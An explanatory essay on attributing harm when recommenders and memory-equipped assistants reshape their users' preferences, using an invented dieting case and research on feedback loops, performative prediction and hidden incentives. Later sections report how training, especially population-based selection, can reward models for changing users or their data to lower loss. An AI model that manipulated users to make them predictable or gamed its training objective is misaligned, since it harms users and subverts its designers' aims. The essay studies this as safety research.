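# Can harm be blamed on the model alone when a recommender or assistant changes its users?

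## What is being claimed when harm is blamed on the model?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a video app, news feed, shop or music service, usually based on what that person did before. A chat assistant answers requests in conversation, and some assistants remember earlier sessions. Both adapt to their users, who in turn pick up interests, opinions and habits partly from what the software shows them. When users change for the worse, critics often say the algorithm caused it. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have studied this accusation, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

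In an invented case, a woman uses a video app for gardening, football and the occasional recipe. In January she watches several weight-loss videos to the end, and the app offers her more. By April dieting fills most of her feed, some of it extreme, and she scrolls past football when it appears. When a friend asks her in June what she likes to watch, she says diet videos, and that nothing else interests her much. By autumn she is ill. Parts of this story resemble things researchers have seen. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, mention studies in which bots that watched unhealthy weight-loss videos tended to receive more of them.

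When a woman becomes unwell after watching recommended videos, her sister may say the algorithm did it. That could mean that ranking software put the videos on the woman's screen, which is plainly true. It could also mean that the woman would be well today without the software, that somebody at the company behaved badly, or that the company owes her money. Evidence for one of these claims may give very little support to the others.

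### How a recommender learns

The app repeatedly selects videos to show the viewer, records what she does with them, and updates its estimate of what she will respond to. It nearly always estimates engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time or replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains why. A company may care about revenue or contented customers, but it has no good way to trace either to a single choice of video, whereas every item in the feed brings an immediate response or the lack of one. The system predicts whether she will watch a given video from how people with similar histories responded to similar videos. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of what comes up leaves records on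 more than half a million videos. Feeds still work this way. X published new code in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the system ranks everything by predicted probability of engagement.

The cycle becomes a feedback loop because each selection limits what the system can learn next. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), the ratings $R_t$ that users give in round $t$, together with all earlier ratings, determine the recommendations $A_{t+1}$ in the next round, and those determine which ratings the system can collect after that. Suppose two people both rate a drama highly. The recommender offers them more drama, they like that too, and it infers that their tastes match. If it had recommended something else, perhaps only one of them would have liked it, and their ratings would have shown the difference.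 The data may also reflect the influence of an older system. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes models that learn from choices people made under a previously deployed recommender.

Nothing so far requires the user's tastes to change. In a small model from *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), they can. A viewer has an attention span, and her watch time equals the quality of the video multiplied by that span. After each video, her new span is half the old one plus the quality of what she has just seen. If her span starts at 1, a video of quality 1 raises it to 1.5, while a video of quality 0.2 lowers it to 0.7. If the system then shows her a video of quality 1, she watches for 1.5 units of time in the first case and 0.7 in the second. She therefore appears in the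 log to be more than twice as keen on the same video, and the whole difference comes from what the system showed her one step earlier. Dean and colleagues point out that common recommender designs can't represent this effect because they treat a viewer's preferences as fixed.

Assistants are part of a similar cycle, but with different signals. Developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers. Within a conversation, each reply also depends on what the user said after the previous one, and this can continue across conversations if the assistant keeps a memory.

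### The three links

Stray and colleagues break the loop into three variables: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think (their beliefs, preferences and emotions). Three causal links connect these variables.

1. What is engaged with affects what is shown. The woman finishes diet videos and the app serves more.
2. What is shown affects what is thought. After weeks of them, she cares more about her weight.
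3. What is thought affects what is engaged with. She now ignores football, and the cycle starts again from a narrower place.

The second link, in which the narrower feed changes what users think, is easy to skip. If a feed narrows without changing anybody's mind, there may be little to complain about, so a study that documents only the narrowing leaves out what people worry about. Only the first link runs through the software, which is why Stray and colleagues hold that nobody can attribute such a loop solely to a recommender.

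The first link is close to a design feature, though its strength varies and platforms block it for some content, such as terrorist material. For the second, the 2023 paper cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of people's feeds and the emotions in their own posts shifted, but it also reports that single media items have small effects on average. The third link, the tendency to pick agreeable content, usually looks weak too. The paper concludes that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small and depend on context. Each step in the invented viewer's story is therefore plausible, but the full sequence is unproven, since the paper reports no known study that measured all three links together on a live recommender.

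### Why a click is weak evidence of a preference

A defender of the app might answer that it gave the woman what she chose. This defence depends on the assumption of revealed preference, that people's behaviour shows what they want.

One problem with inferring a user's taste from her clicks is that she can click only on what the app offers, and people pay more attention to items near the top. If she opens the first, third and sixth of ten posts, the system has to estimate how much of that reflects her taste and how much reflects the posts' positions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists this among the routine difficulties of building recommenders.

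Impulse is a deeper problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Longer sessions would be a reasonable sign of a happier user if system 1 played no part in her choices, but when it does, she may keep watching after she would, on reflection, have stopped. The paper adds that even without system 1, more engagement can fail to mean more benefit. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that the data are skewed towards impulsive behaviour. Fast reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered ones, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that optimises prediction will favour them.

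*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows how much work it can take for users to correct a platform's record of their preferences. A listener wants calm music while she works, but she decides on impulse how long to keep listening, and the platform gains when she listens longer. Suppose, for illustration, that she listens to ten songs on average when the music is lively and four when it is calm. If she accepts whatever the platform offers, it has no incentive to offer calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the platform, she must refuse lively music more than six times in ten, even though she enjoys it in the moment.

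*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides some direct evidence of the gap. It found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for them. YouTube had a simpler form of the problem before 2012, when it optimised for clicks and clickbait thumbnails spread. It switched to watch time, which is a better measure but still tracks behaviour. Asking people what they want helps up to a point, but Lerman notes that exposure may reshape values as well as clicks. The woman, for example, told her friend in June that she wanted diet videos.

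### The candidates for blame

"The algorithm" can refer to several things, and people and firms stand around all of them.

| Candidate | What it is | Its part in the viewer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained predictor itself | Predicted, correctly, that she would watch |
| Training procedure | The data and the target from which the model learned | Rewarded accurate prediction of watch time |
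| Deployed system | The model with its interface, memory, retraining schedule and business rules | Put diet videos at the top and set no limit on them |
| Company | The organisation that builds, runs and earns from the system | Chose the target and the rules |
| Content creators | The people who make the videos | Made extreme ones because those found an audience |
| User | The viewer | Watched, came back, stopped clicking on football |

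People most often confuse the upper rows with each other. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions". A trained model predicted how likely a user was to like, comment on or otherwise respond to a post, and a formula added up those predictions using weights that staff had set by hand. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the company had realised by 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The model's predictions may have been perfectly accurate, so a complaint about the result is more naturally a complaint about the weights staff chose.

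Publishing a recommender's "algorithm" reveals only part of the system. Twitter released code in March 2023, but Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the trained models were left out for privacy reasons and that the engagement weights were not in the code because staff changed them too often. Narayanan adds that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Taken literally, then, "the algorithm did it" blames one of the less important parts of the system. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called X's later release less transparent than it might seem, since a trained model now controls the selection.

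There are more people behind each row of the table. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows a model from the team that frames the task, through those who gather data, train the model and choose among versions, to those who monitor it in use. Some of its components often come from other firms. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A flaw can enter at any stage and grow at the next, though Cooper and colleagues regard tracing it as technically hard but not impossible.

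### Cause, blame and liability

A causal attribution is a claim about what made a difference to the outcome. A model can be a cause in this sense, and so can a video or a bad month.

Moral attribution identifies who deserves blame. Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires fault as well as causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome, could have known of the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A company that had seen internal evidence about diet videos would be more open to blame than one that had not. The viewer acted, but she could see almost nothing of how the feed responded to her.

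The model fits this scheme badly. Cooper and colleagues, who include the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, repeat her comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. Some philosophers question whether only humans can be moral agents. Others worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people lose control over complex machines and so can no longer fairly be held responsible for what the machines do. Ordinary intuition is less strict than Nissenbaum's. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked participants to judge an AI system, its developer and its user separately in a case of medical prioritisation. Their comments suggest that those who saw the system as constrained by its programming blamed it less, though this doesn't establish whether their judgements were right.

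Legal attribution identifies who must answer in court for a harm. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused, and a person who did cause harm may owe nothing because the conduct was lawful or the law in question does not cover that sort of loss. Modern law places responsibility only on human beings and on bodies such as companies and states, so a model cannot be liable, however much it contributed to the harm.

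### A strong claim and a weak one

The causal claim can be strong or weak. The strong form is that the model's properties suffice to explain the harm. The weak form is that the harm would not have occurred without the model. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

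Suppose the woman's brother had used the same app, with the same model, and watched the same videos in January. He gets bored within a week and goes back to football, and his feed changes to match. He is fine, so the model's properties alone do not explain what happened to her. Suppose also that she would have stayed well if she had used a plain feed of accounts she follows, newest first. Then the weak claim is true of her, even though the strong one is false.

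The weak claim is also easy to satisfy, since the diet videos pass the same test and so, perhaps, does whatever made January bad. Each was necessary but not sufficient. Blaming the model *alone* requires the strong claim or something near it.

If the model harmed nearly everyone who used it, it would be fair to treat users as background, much as people name the match as the cause of a fire and leave out the oxygen. The strong form is harder to defend if, as Stray and colleagues think possible, effects are small for most people and large for a few, because then the difference between those few and everyone else is a large part of what needs explaining.

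A company can still be liable for harm that its model did not cause alone. When several causes are each necessary for a harm but sufficient only together, the law commonly holds each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. A victim's unusual vulnerability does not reduce the defendant's liability.

The weak form can also fail when the model did contribute. If two hunters fire at once and each shot would have killed, the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, yet both seem responsible. Similarly, if the woman also used a second app with a similar feed, she might have been harmed even without the first. Some legal theorists therefore ask whether a factor was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this test needs reliable generalisations and that human decisions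 do not follow settled patterns. The objection is strong here because two of the three links depend on a person's thinking.

Finally, "without the model" is incomplete until someone specifies what would have replaced the model. The woman might have stayed well with a chronological feed but fallen just as ill with last year's recommender.

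## How does the loop strengthen a preference, and when does it fade?

The woman in the invented case watched far more diet videos in April than in January. Her taste may have stayed the same while the app learned from the videos she finished and offered her more diet videos and fewer football videos. Or she may have come to want diet videos more. The company's records would show a rising count of diet videos either way.

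In a data loop, the model trains on choices it helped to shape, but the users don't change. In a preference loop they do, and the model trains on what they do afterward. The two can run together, but they call for different remedies. A company can stop a data loop by changing the feed, because the woman's old taste is still there. After a preference loop, changing the feed may not be enough, because she might look for diet videos on another app.

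### The data loop

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated the data loop on its own, using 100 users whose preferences never change. In every round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item she hasn't picked before, guided partly by her own taste and partly by the item's rank.

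They compared four common kinds of recommender. The first ranks items by popularity, the second matches items' attributes to the user, and the third follows the choices of the user's friends. The fourth uses matrix factorisation, which infers a short list of hidden traits for every user and item from past choices. For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one that ranks items by their true benefit to the user.

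They measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Some overlap is healthy, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. They therefore measured how far the overlap exceeded its level under the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, then drifted back to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained every round on all earlier choices, all but the random one pushed the overlap between users above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in benefit to users. Users who did worse than they would have under ideal recommendations tended to be those who had become most like their neighbours. The paper suggests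 that people with unusual tastes may lose most.

Nobody's taste changed in this simulation, so a narrowing record of behaviour does not prove that a feed has changed what anyone wants. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence both raised users' benefit and reduced the excess overlap.

### One user's taste

The preference loop needs a rule for how people change. Let $p$ be the strength of the woman's taste for diet videos, starting at 1. The feed follows her taste, so her exposure is $kp$. Each round, exposure adds $m$ times its own amount to her taste, and her taste also loses a fraction $d$ as the rest of life competes for her attention. Her taste in the next round is

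$$p_{t+1} = (1 - d + mk)\,p_t.$$

This equation is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real person. Taste grows only if $mk$ exceeds $d$. With $k = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, everything depends on $m$:

| How strongly exposure moves taste ($m$) | Multiplier per round | Taste after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

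The woman might have an $m$ of 0.5 and her brother an $m$ of 0.2. They use the same app with the same model, yet her taste grows by more than half while his fades. The feed affects him too, since without its influence his interest would have fallen to 0.60 instead of 0.90.

The app's designers can change the result without changing either person. If they halve $k$ to 0.1, the woman's taste stays where it started. If they raise it to 0.3, her brother's taste grows too. Because $m$ and $k$ are multiplied together, neither has an effect without the other, which will matter when we divide the change among its causes.

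The equation is also obviously wrong over many rounds. After a hundred, the woman's taste would be more than 130 times its starting strength, which is meaningless. A serious model has to specify what happens as a taste becomes very strong, and the published models differ on this.

### Models in which the user changes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied one user and a set of unrelated items. They call a loop degenerate when the user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if the interests may return and strong if they move away permanently. One of their cases is linear and behaves much like the equation above.

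In their simulations, the recommender that drove users' interests away from where they started fastest was an "oracle" that knew those interests exactly, so better prediction may not solve the problem. Less accurate models were slower, presumably because their mistakes showed users other items. Exploration, in which the system sometimes shows items other than its current best guess, also slowed the process, as did a steadily growing pool of items.

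Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that, in the earlier model, a user's reaction to one item gives no information about similar items, although real recommenders depend on such similarities. They instead used matrix factorisation, which gives each user a vector of traits $u$ and each item a vector $x$. The item's score for that user is the product $u^\top x$. A positive score predicts that the user will like the item more often than not. The system favours high-scoring items, records the user's response and adjusts $u$.

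They then assumed that users drift. If an item's score is positive, the user is always slightly more likely to like it than the system predicts, and if the score is negative, slightly less likely. The drift is largest for moderate scores and shrinks once the user has a firm opinion, but it never reverses.

From this they proved that user and system never settle down. Suppose the system predicts that the woman will like 60 per cent of diet videos and she likes 62 per cent. The system raises its estimate, and under the drift assumption she again turns out a little keener than predicted. The only resting point is a user with no leanings at all, and the slightest leaning carries her away from it. (The proof needs the available items to vary along every trait.)

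This is close to setting $d$ to zero in the one-user equation. The multiplier is then $1 + mk$, which exceeds 1 for anyone whom exposure affects at all. The theorem assumes that people never lose interest by themselves, but gives no evidence for that assumption. In the simulations, more sensitive users moved faster. Kalimeris and colleagues concluded that how far the effects go is "ultimately up to the user", which is an odd description because users don't choose how sensitive they are.

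Another simulation used 100,000 items, of which between 0.1 and 1 per cent were "problematic". Users who initially leaned towards the problematic items became increasingly likely to see one, however rare those items were. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led users towards them. In the woman's case, low-calorie recipes might have done this.

Kalimeris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, also ran a three-week test on its video recommender. They selected users whose videos over a week had averaged more than 25 per cent borderline nudity, according to a classifier. They cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for about 37,000 of these users and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. The gap in exposure between the groups widened over time, and likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent in the treated group. The test suggests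 that the company could show less of this material without losing engagement. It is weak evidence of a preference loop, because a feed that demotes certain videos will show fewer of them anyway, and the researchers did not report whether users came to want them less.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a user whose taste eventually settles. Each recommendation pulls her taste part of the way towards the item shown, and the pull weakens over time because established tastes tend to be stable. The recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation and balances using what it has learned with trying alternatives. It treats her taste as fixed, although its recommendations change that taste. Its estimate still matches her taste once it settles, because her taste has become the average of what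 the recommender shows her.

Where she ends up depends on how hard the system exploits its estimates, which the authors represent with a number $a$. Consider a version with only two kinds of video, diet and football. If $y$ is the share of diet in both her feed and her taste once things settle, then

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(2y - 1)}}.$$

With $a = 1$, the only solution is an even split. With $a = 3$, there are also solutions at about 93 per cent and 7 per cent. These extra solutions appear when $a$ exceeds 2. A viewer who starts at 60 per cent diet goes to 50 per cent under the cautious setting and, on average, to 93 per cent under the aggressive one. Lankireddy and colleagues proved that, in general, when exploitation is below a certain level, everyone ends at the same point wherever they began. Above some critical level, there can be several end points, and a person's starting taste helps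 determine which one she reaches.

The feed also changes the viewer when it leads her to an even split, so that outcome is less safe than it may sound. In this model, if she loves football and has no interest in diet videos, a feed that shows both at random gives her a mild taste for each. Heavy exploration prevents polarisation by making her preferences less distinctive.

A user's susceptibility also has different effects in different models. In the one-user equation, it determines whether her taste grows or fades. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, how fast a user changes doesn't affect the set of possible end points, and in Kalimeris and colleagues' model it affects only how quickly she moves away from the middle. The fading term explains much of the difference. If taste decays by itself, a person who is hard to influence can lose the feed's effect as fast as she acquires it, whereas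 without decay even slight influence accumulates. Whether people's interests fade, and how fast, is therefore one of the most important facts to establish about them, and it can't be derived from theory.

### Accurate about people it has changed

Predictions can alter what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts, crime forecasts and recommendations can work similarly.

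In their notation, $\theta$ stands for a model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or error, on the data it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

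Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a viewer who either finishes a video or doesn't. Suppose one group of viewers would finish 70 per cent of diet videos if predictions had no effect, and the true figure rises by two points for every ten points the prediction is above 50 per cent. A second group of equal size starts at 30 per cent and is pushed down in the same way. If the model predicts 70 per cent for the first group, the true figure rises to 74. Retraining raises the prediction to 74, which moves the true figure to 74.8. With further retraining the two meet at 75, where the model is stable and its prediction is exactly right.

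The optimal model predicts that the same group will finish about 83 per cent of videos, but they finish about 77 per cent. Although its prediction is off by nearly seven points, its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. Viewers who finish 77 per cent of videos are more predictable than viewers who finish 75 per cent, and this lowers the error by more than the overshoot raises it. A model can therefore improve its score by changing what people do. The next section discusses whether training rewards this.

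Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats the stable model as a good approximation of the optimal one under certain assumptions. Without such assumptions, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). They developed methods that aim at the optimum directly.

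"Optimal" here means minimizing the deployer's loss, regardless of what is good for the viewer, so an optimal recommender could be disastrous for its users.

The theory also fits feeds imperfectly. It assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, but a woman who has watched diet videos for three months may respond to the same model differently than she did at the start. Kalimeris and colleagues add that many real recommenders, including those based on matrix factorisation, do not meet the theory's conditions. The theory also does not distinguish the two loops, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ shows that the data changed but not whether the people did.

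### Many users at once

When many people share a recommender, one person's behaviour can change what another sees. Lankireddy and colleagues extended their model to groups and found that everyone's tastes converge under weak exploitation, while under strong exploitation users form clusters that each prefer a different kind of item.

The system's description of a user can decide which cluster she joins. In one simulation, the first and third of three users had nearly identical profiles. When the third made only 2 per cent of the visits, the system lacked the data to tell her from the first and gave her similar recommendations, and her taste came to match the first user's. When she made 49 per cent of the visits, the system learned to treat her separately and her taste diverged from the first user's. An occasional user may thus acquire a heavy user's tastes, which matters for attribution because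 the heavy user's history is then part of what changed her.

In a simulation of 100 users with randomly generated profiles, about 70 ended up with the same favourite item. The researchers then arranged the profiles so that the system could learn everyone's preferences accurately, and all 100 users came to share one favourite. They think the system probably could not personalise for so many people, and that its task became easier as users' tastes grew more alike.

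When a chat assistant has memory, the loop may also hold a preference in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which every user has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$. In each round, it moves $M$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$, and its influence in turn moves $V$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $M$. Because $M$ reflects the user's past values, the assistant pulls her back towards them. Her neighbours, random exploration and feedback from her surroundings also affect her values.

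Suppose circumstances change steadily and the user's values lag behind them. If we ignore neighbours and randomness, the model's equations imply that the assistant multiplies this lag by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a slow-learning assistant ($\lambda = 0.1$) makes her lag three times as far behind as she would alone, and a faster-learning one ($\lambda = 0.4$) makes her lag one and a half times as far.

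Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in, and they favour assistants that adapt as people change. They also describe "trust traps", in which a user and her assistant remain in close agreement while both lose touch with the world around them. This can happen in their model because people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is accurate.

Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. One is that an assistant that adheres more closely to its picture of the user also influences her more. Another is that each set of social conditions has a best-fitting set of values, so falling behind always counts as a loss, although the paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The model is useful mainly because it shows that feedback can affect a preference without exaggerating it, for example by sustaining an interest that would otherwise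 have faded.

### What simulations cannot show about real people

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome, but not that real people meet those assumptions. The results here depend largely on what each simulation assumed about tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt held users' tastes fixed and still got narrower behaviour. Kalimeris and colleagues made tastes reinforce themselves and got divergence, while Lankireddy and colleagues let tastes follow whatever the feed shows and got convergence. None of the three measured how much a recommended video changes a real viewer's preferences or how long the change lasts.

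Real data sets add only limited support to these findings. Kalimeris and colleagues ran some of their simulations on film and song ratings, but the ratings supplied only the items and the starting tastes of the 50 most active raters. All later changes in those tastes came from the drift assumption. Perdomo and colleagues similarly tested their theory by starting with a real data set and modelling the response to predictions.

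According to Dean and colleagues, most simulators also treat the available items as fixed, which leaves out the people who make the content. In the invented case, some creators made extreme diet videos because those found an audience, so a simulation with a fixed stock of videos would miss part of the loop.

Fitting a model to a platform's records would not settle the matter either. Suppose the app shows the woman 20 diet videos a week in January and she finishes 10. In April it shows her 60 and she finishes 30. Her viewing has tripled, but she still finishes half of what she is shown, so a data loop with no change in taste would explain the figures. If she instead finishes 45 of the 60, a preference loop looks more likely, although the app may just have become better at picking diet videos that suit her.

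Researchers could separate these possibilities by offering her the same videos in the same order in January and April, regardless of her history. If she chose more diet videos the second time, something about her would have changed. To find out whether the feed caused the change, they would also need to compare her with similar people whose feeds had not adapted to their clicks.

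## Can training reward a model for changing its users?

In the coin example, the model with the lowest error gained by making viewers more predictable, but repeated retraining settled on a different model. Other ways of training might find a model that gains this way, because a recommender can always improve its score either by predicting the woman better or by making her easier to predict. By April she finishes most diet videos and skips football, so even a model that has learned little about her will usually guess right.

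Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this kind of change "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. If engineers train a crash predictor in summer and snow later changes the data, the shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A feed can shift its data by changing its users' interests or by changing who uses it. If football fans get poor recommendations and leave, the remaining users may be easier to predict even though nobody's interests have changed. Auto-induced shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the collisions it predicts.

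### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise the system's performance. As used in this literature, the term doesn't imply that the system wants anything. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, any model would score better if it fitted the answers to its final test, and engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

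In the woman's case, the incentive exists if single-minded viewers are easier to predict than viewers with mixed tastes. Training can still hide it by comparing each prediction only with her response to that same video, because the training signal then doesn't reflect how a video in March changed her responses in May. Even when training reveals the incentive, the model may not pursue it, perhaps because the model is too small or because predicting her better is an easier way to gain.

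The complaint that "the app was rewarded for making her obsessive" could therefore mean that the incentive was present, which depends on the score and the users; that it was revealed, which depends on the training procedure; or that the app pursued it, which depends on the finished model.

### A test with two predictions

Because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive for dull reasons, Krueger and colleagues built a problem so simple that a learner could hardly miss one. It has no users and no inputs. In each round, the learner outputs two numbers, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, as predictions of two random quantities:

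$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1).$$

Both quantities average zero, and $y_2$ always has a variance of 1. The variance of $y_1$ depends on a hidden state $s$. When $s$ is 1, $y_1$ varies, and when $s$ is 0, $y_1$ is always exactly zero. The loss is the squared error, so the most accurate prediction for both is zero in either state. (The paper's introduction swaps the two labels.)

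The prediction of $y_2$ sets the state $s$ for the next round, which is 0 if $\hat{y}_2$ is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The learner can make $y_1$ perfectly predictable by giving a wrong answer about $y_2$.

If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors, a learner that predicts zero for both has an expected loss of 2 in every round. Predicting 0.6 for $y_2$ instead adds 0.36 to the loss each round, but from the next round on it also removes the 1 that $y_1$ would have added, so the loss falls to 1.36. The designers want the learner to predict zero, and it fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$.

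Ordinary gradient descent passes because, after each round, it adjusts the predictions in the direction that would have reduced that round's loss, treating the state as fixed. The expected error on $y_2$ is smallest when $\hat{y}_2$ is zero, so the adjustments on average move $\hat{y}_2$ towards zero. The reduction in error on $y_1$ comes a round later, and no gradient connects it to the prediction that caused it.

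Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Although the loss stays the same and each learner still uses gradient descent, learners in large populations often failed the test. The targets are random, so a few learners' predictions can rise above 0.5 by chance. Once $y_1$ stops varying for those learners, their losses drop, and the procedure copies them. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both raised the failure rate.

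Learners failed even when selection followed every round, so selection's longer time horizon doesn't fully explain this effect. The researchers suggest that correlation between a learner's successive predictions also plays a part. A learner whose prediction is above 0.5 now was probably above 0.5 one round ago, so its current loss already includes the benefit of that earlier prediction.

In a companion test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Training counts only the current reward, so the learner should defect. Plain Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards received for it, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had to give it a favourable start to get this result, but they did not need an outer loop, so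 the choice of basic algorithm can matter too.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up accuracy in one copy, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so giving up accuracy no longer helps the first learner get selected. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. But with only ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still appeared up to 20 per cent of the time.

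Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. There, a user's interest in a topic rises slightly whenever the recommender puts it at the top, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, in one condition, copied the most accurate one every ten steps. Over 20 trials, this selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also made users' interests move faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

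An accurate recommender might change these users more even without selection, since it keeps showing them what they like. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with selection had shifted their users more than the others had, but at low accuracy they had shifted them less. The comparison is imperfect because shifting users is itself a way to become accurate. The researchers also built the simulation so that exposure increases interest, so it can show only that selection speeds up such a shift. Adding context swapping made no significant difference to the shift. The copies of the audience become less alike over time, and recommendations that suit one copy may not suit another.

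### The procedure and the weights

In the two-prediction test, changing the outer loop changed the behaviour, even though the learner, the loss and the environment stayed the same. By the but-for test, the outer loop is therefore a cause of the failure, and blaming only the model leaves that cause out. According to Krueger and colleagues, a performance metric specifies the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means. An engineer who adds selection to speed up training may not realise that it also changes the means.

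Someone who blames the model could answer that the behaviour is now in the weights, however it got there. If another company copied the trained model without the training procedure, the copy would still predict 0.6. That is true, and it matters in practice because withdrawing the model stops the behaviour at once.

But in this test the weights contain only the number 0.6, and nothing in that number refers to the variance of $y_1$. In an environment where predictions don't set the state, it would be a slightly bad guess with no further effect, so an inspector who had only the model could not tell an exploit from an error. Replacing the model would not help for long, since the same procedure would tend to produce another like it. If engineers kept the model and stopped the selection, further gradient descent would move the prediction back towards zero. The weights produce the behaviour, but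 explaining their values also requires knowing the training procedure and the environment.

### User tampering

A model with only two numbers can't hold much of a strategy, but a larger one can, and some training methods are designed to reward strategy. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over a series of decisions, so later benefits count. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied what this could mean for a news feed.

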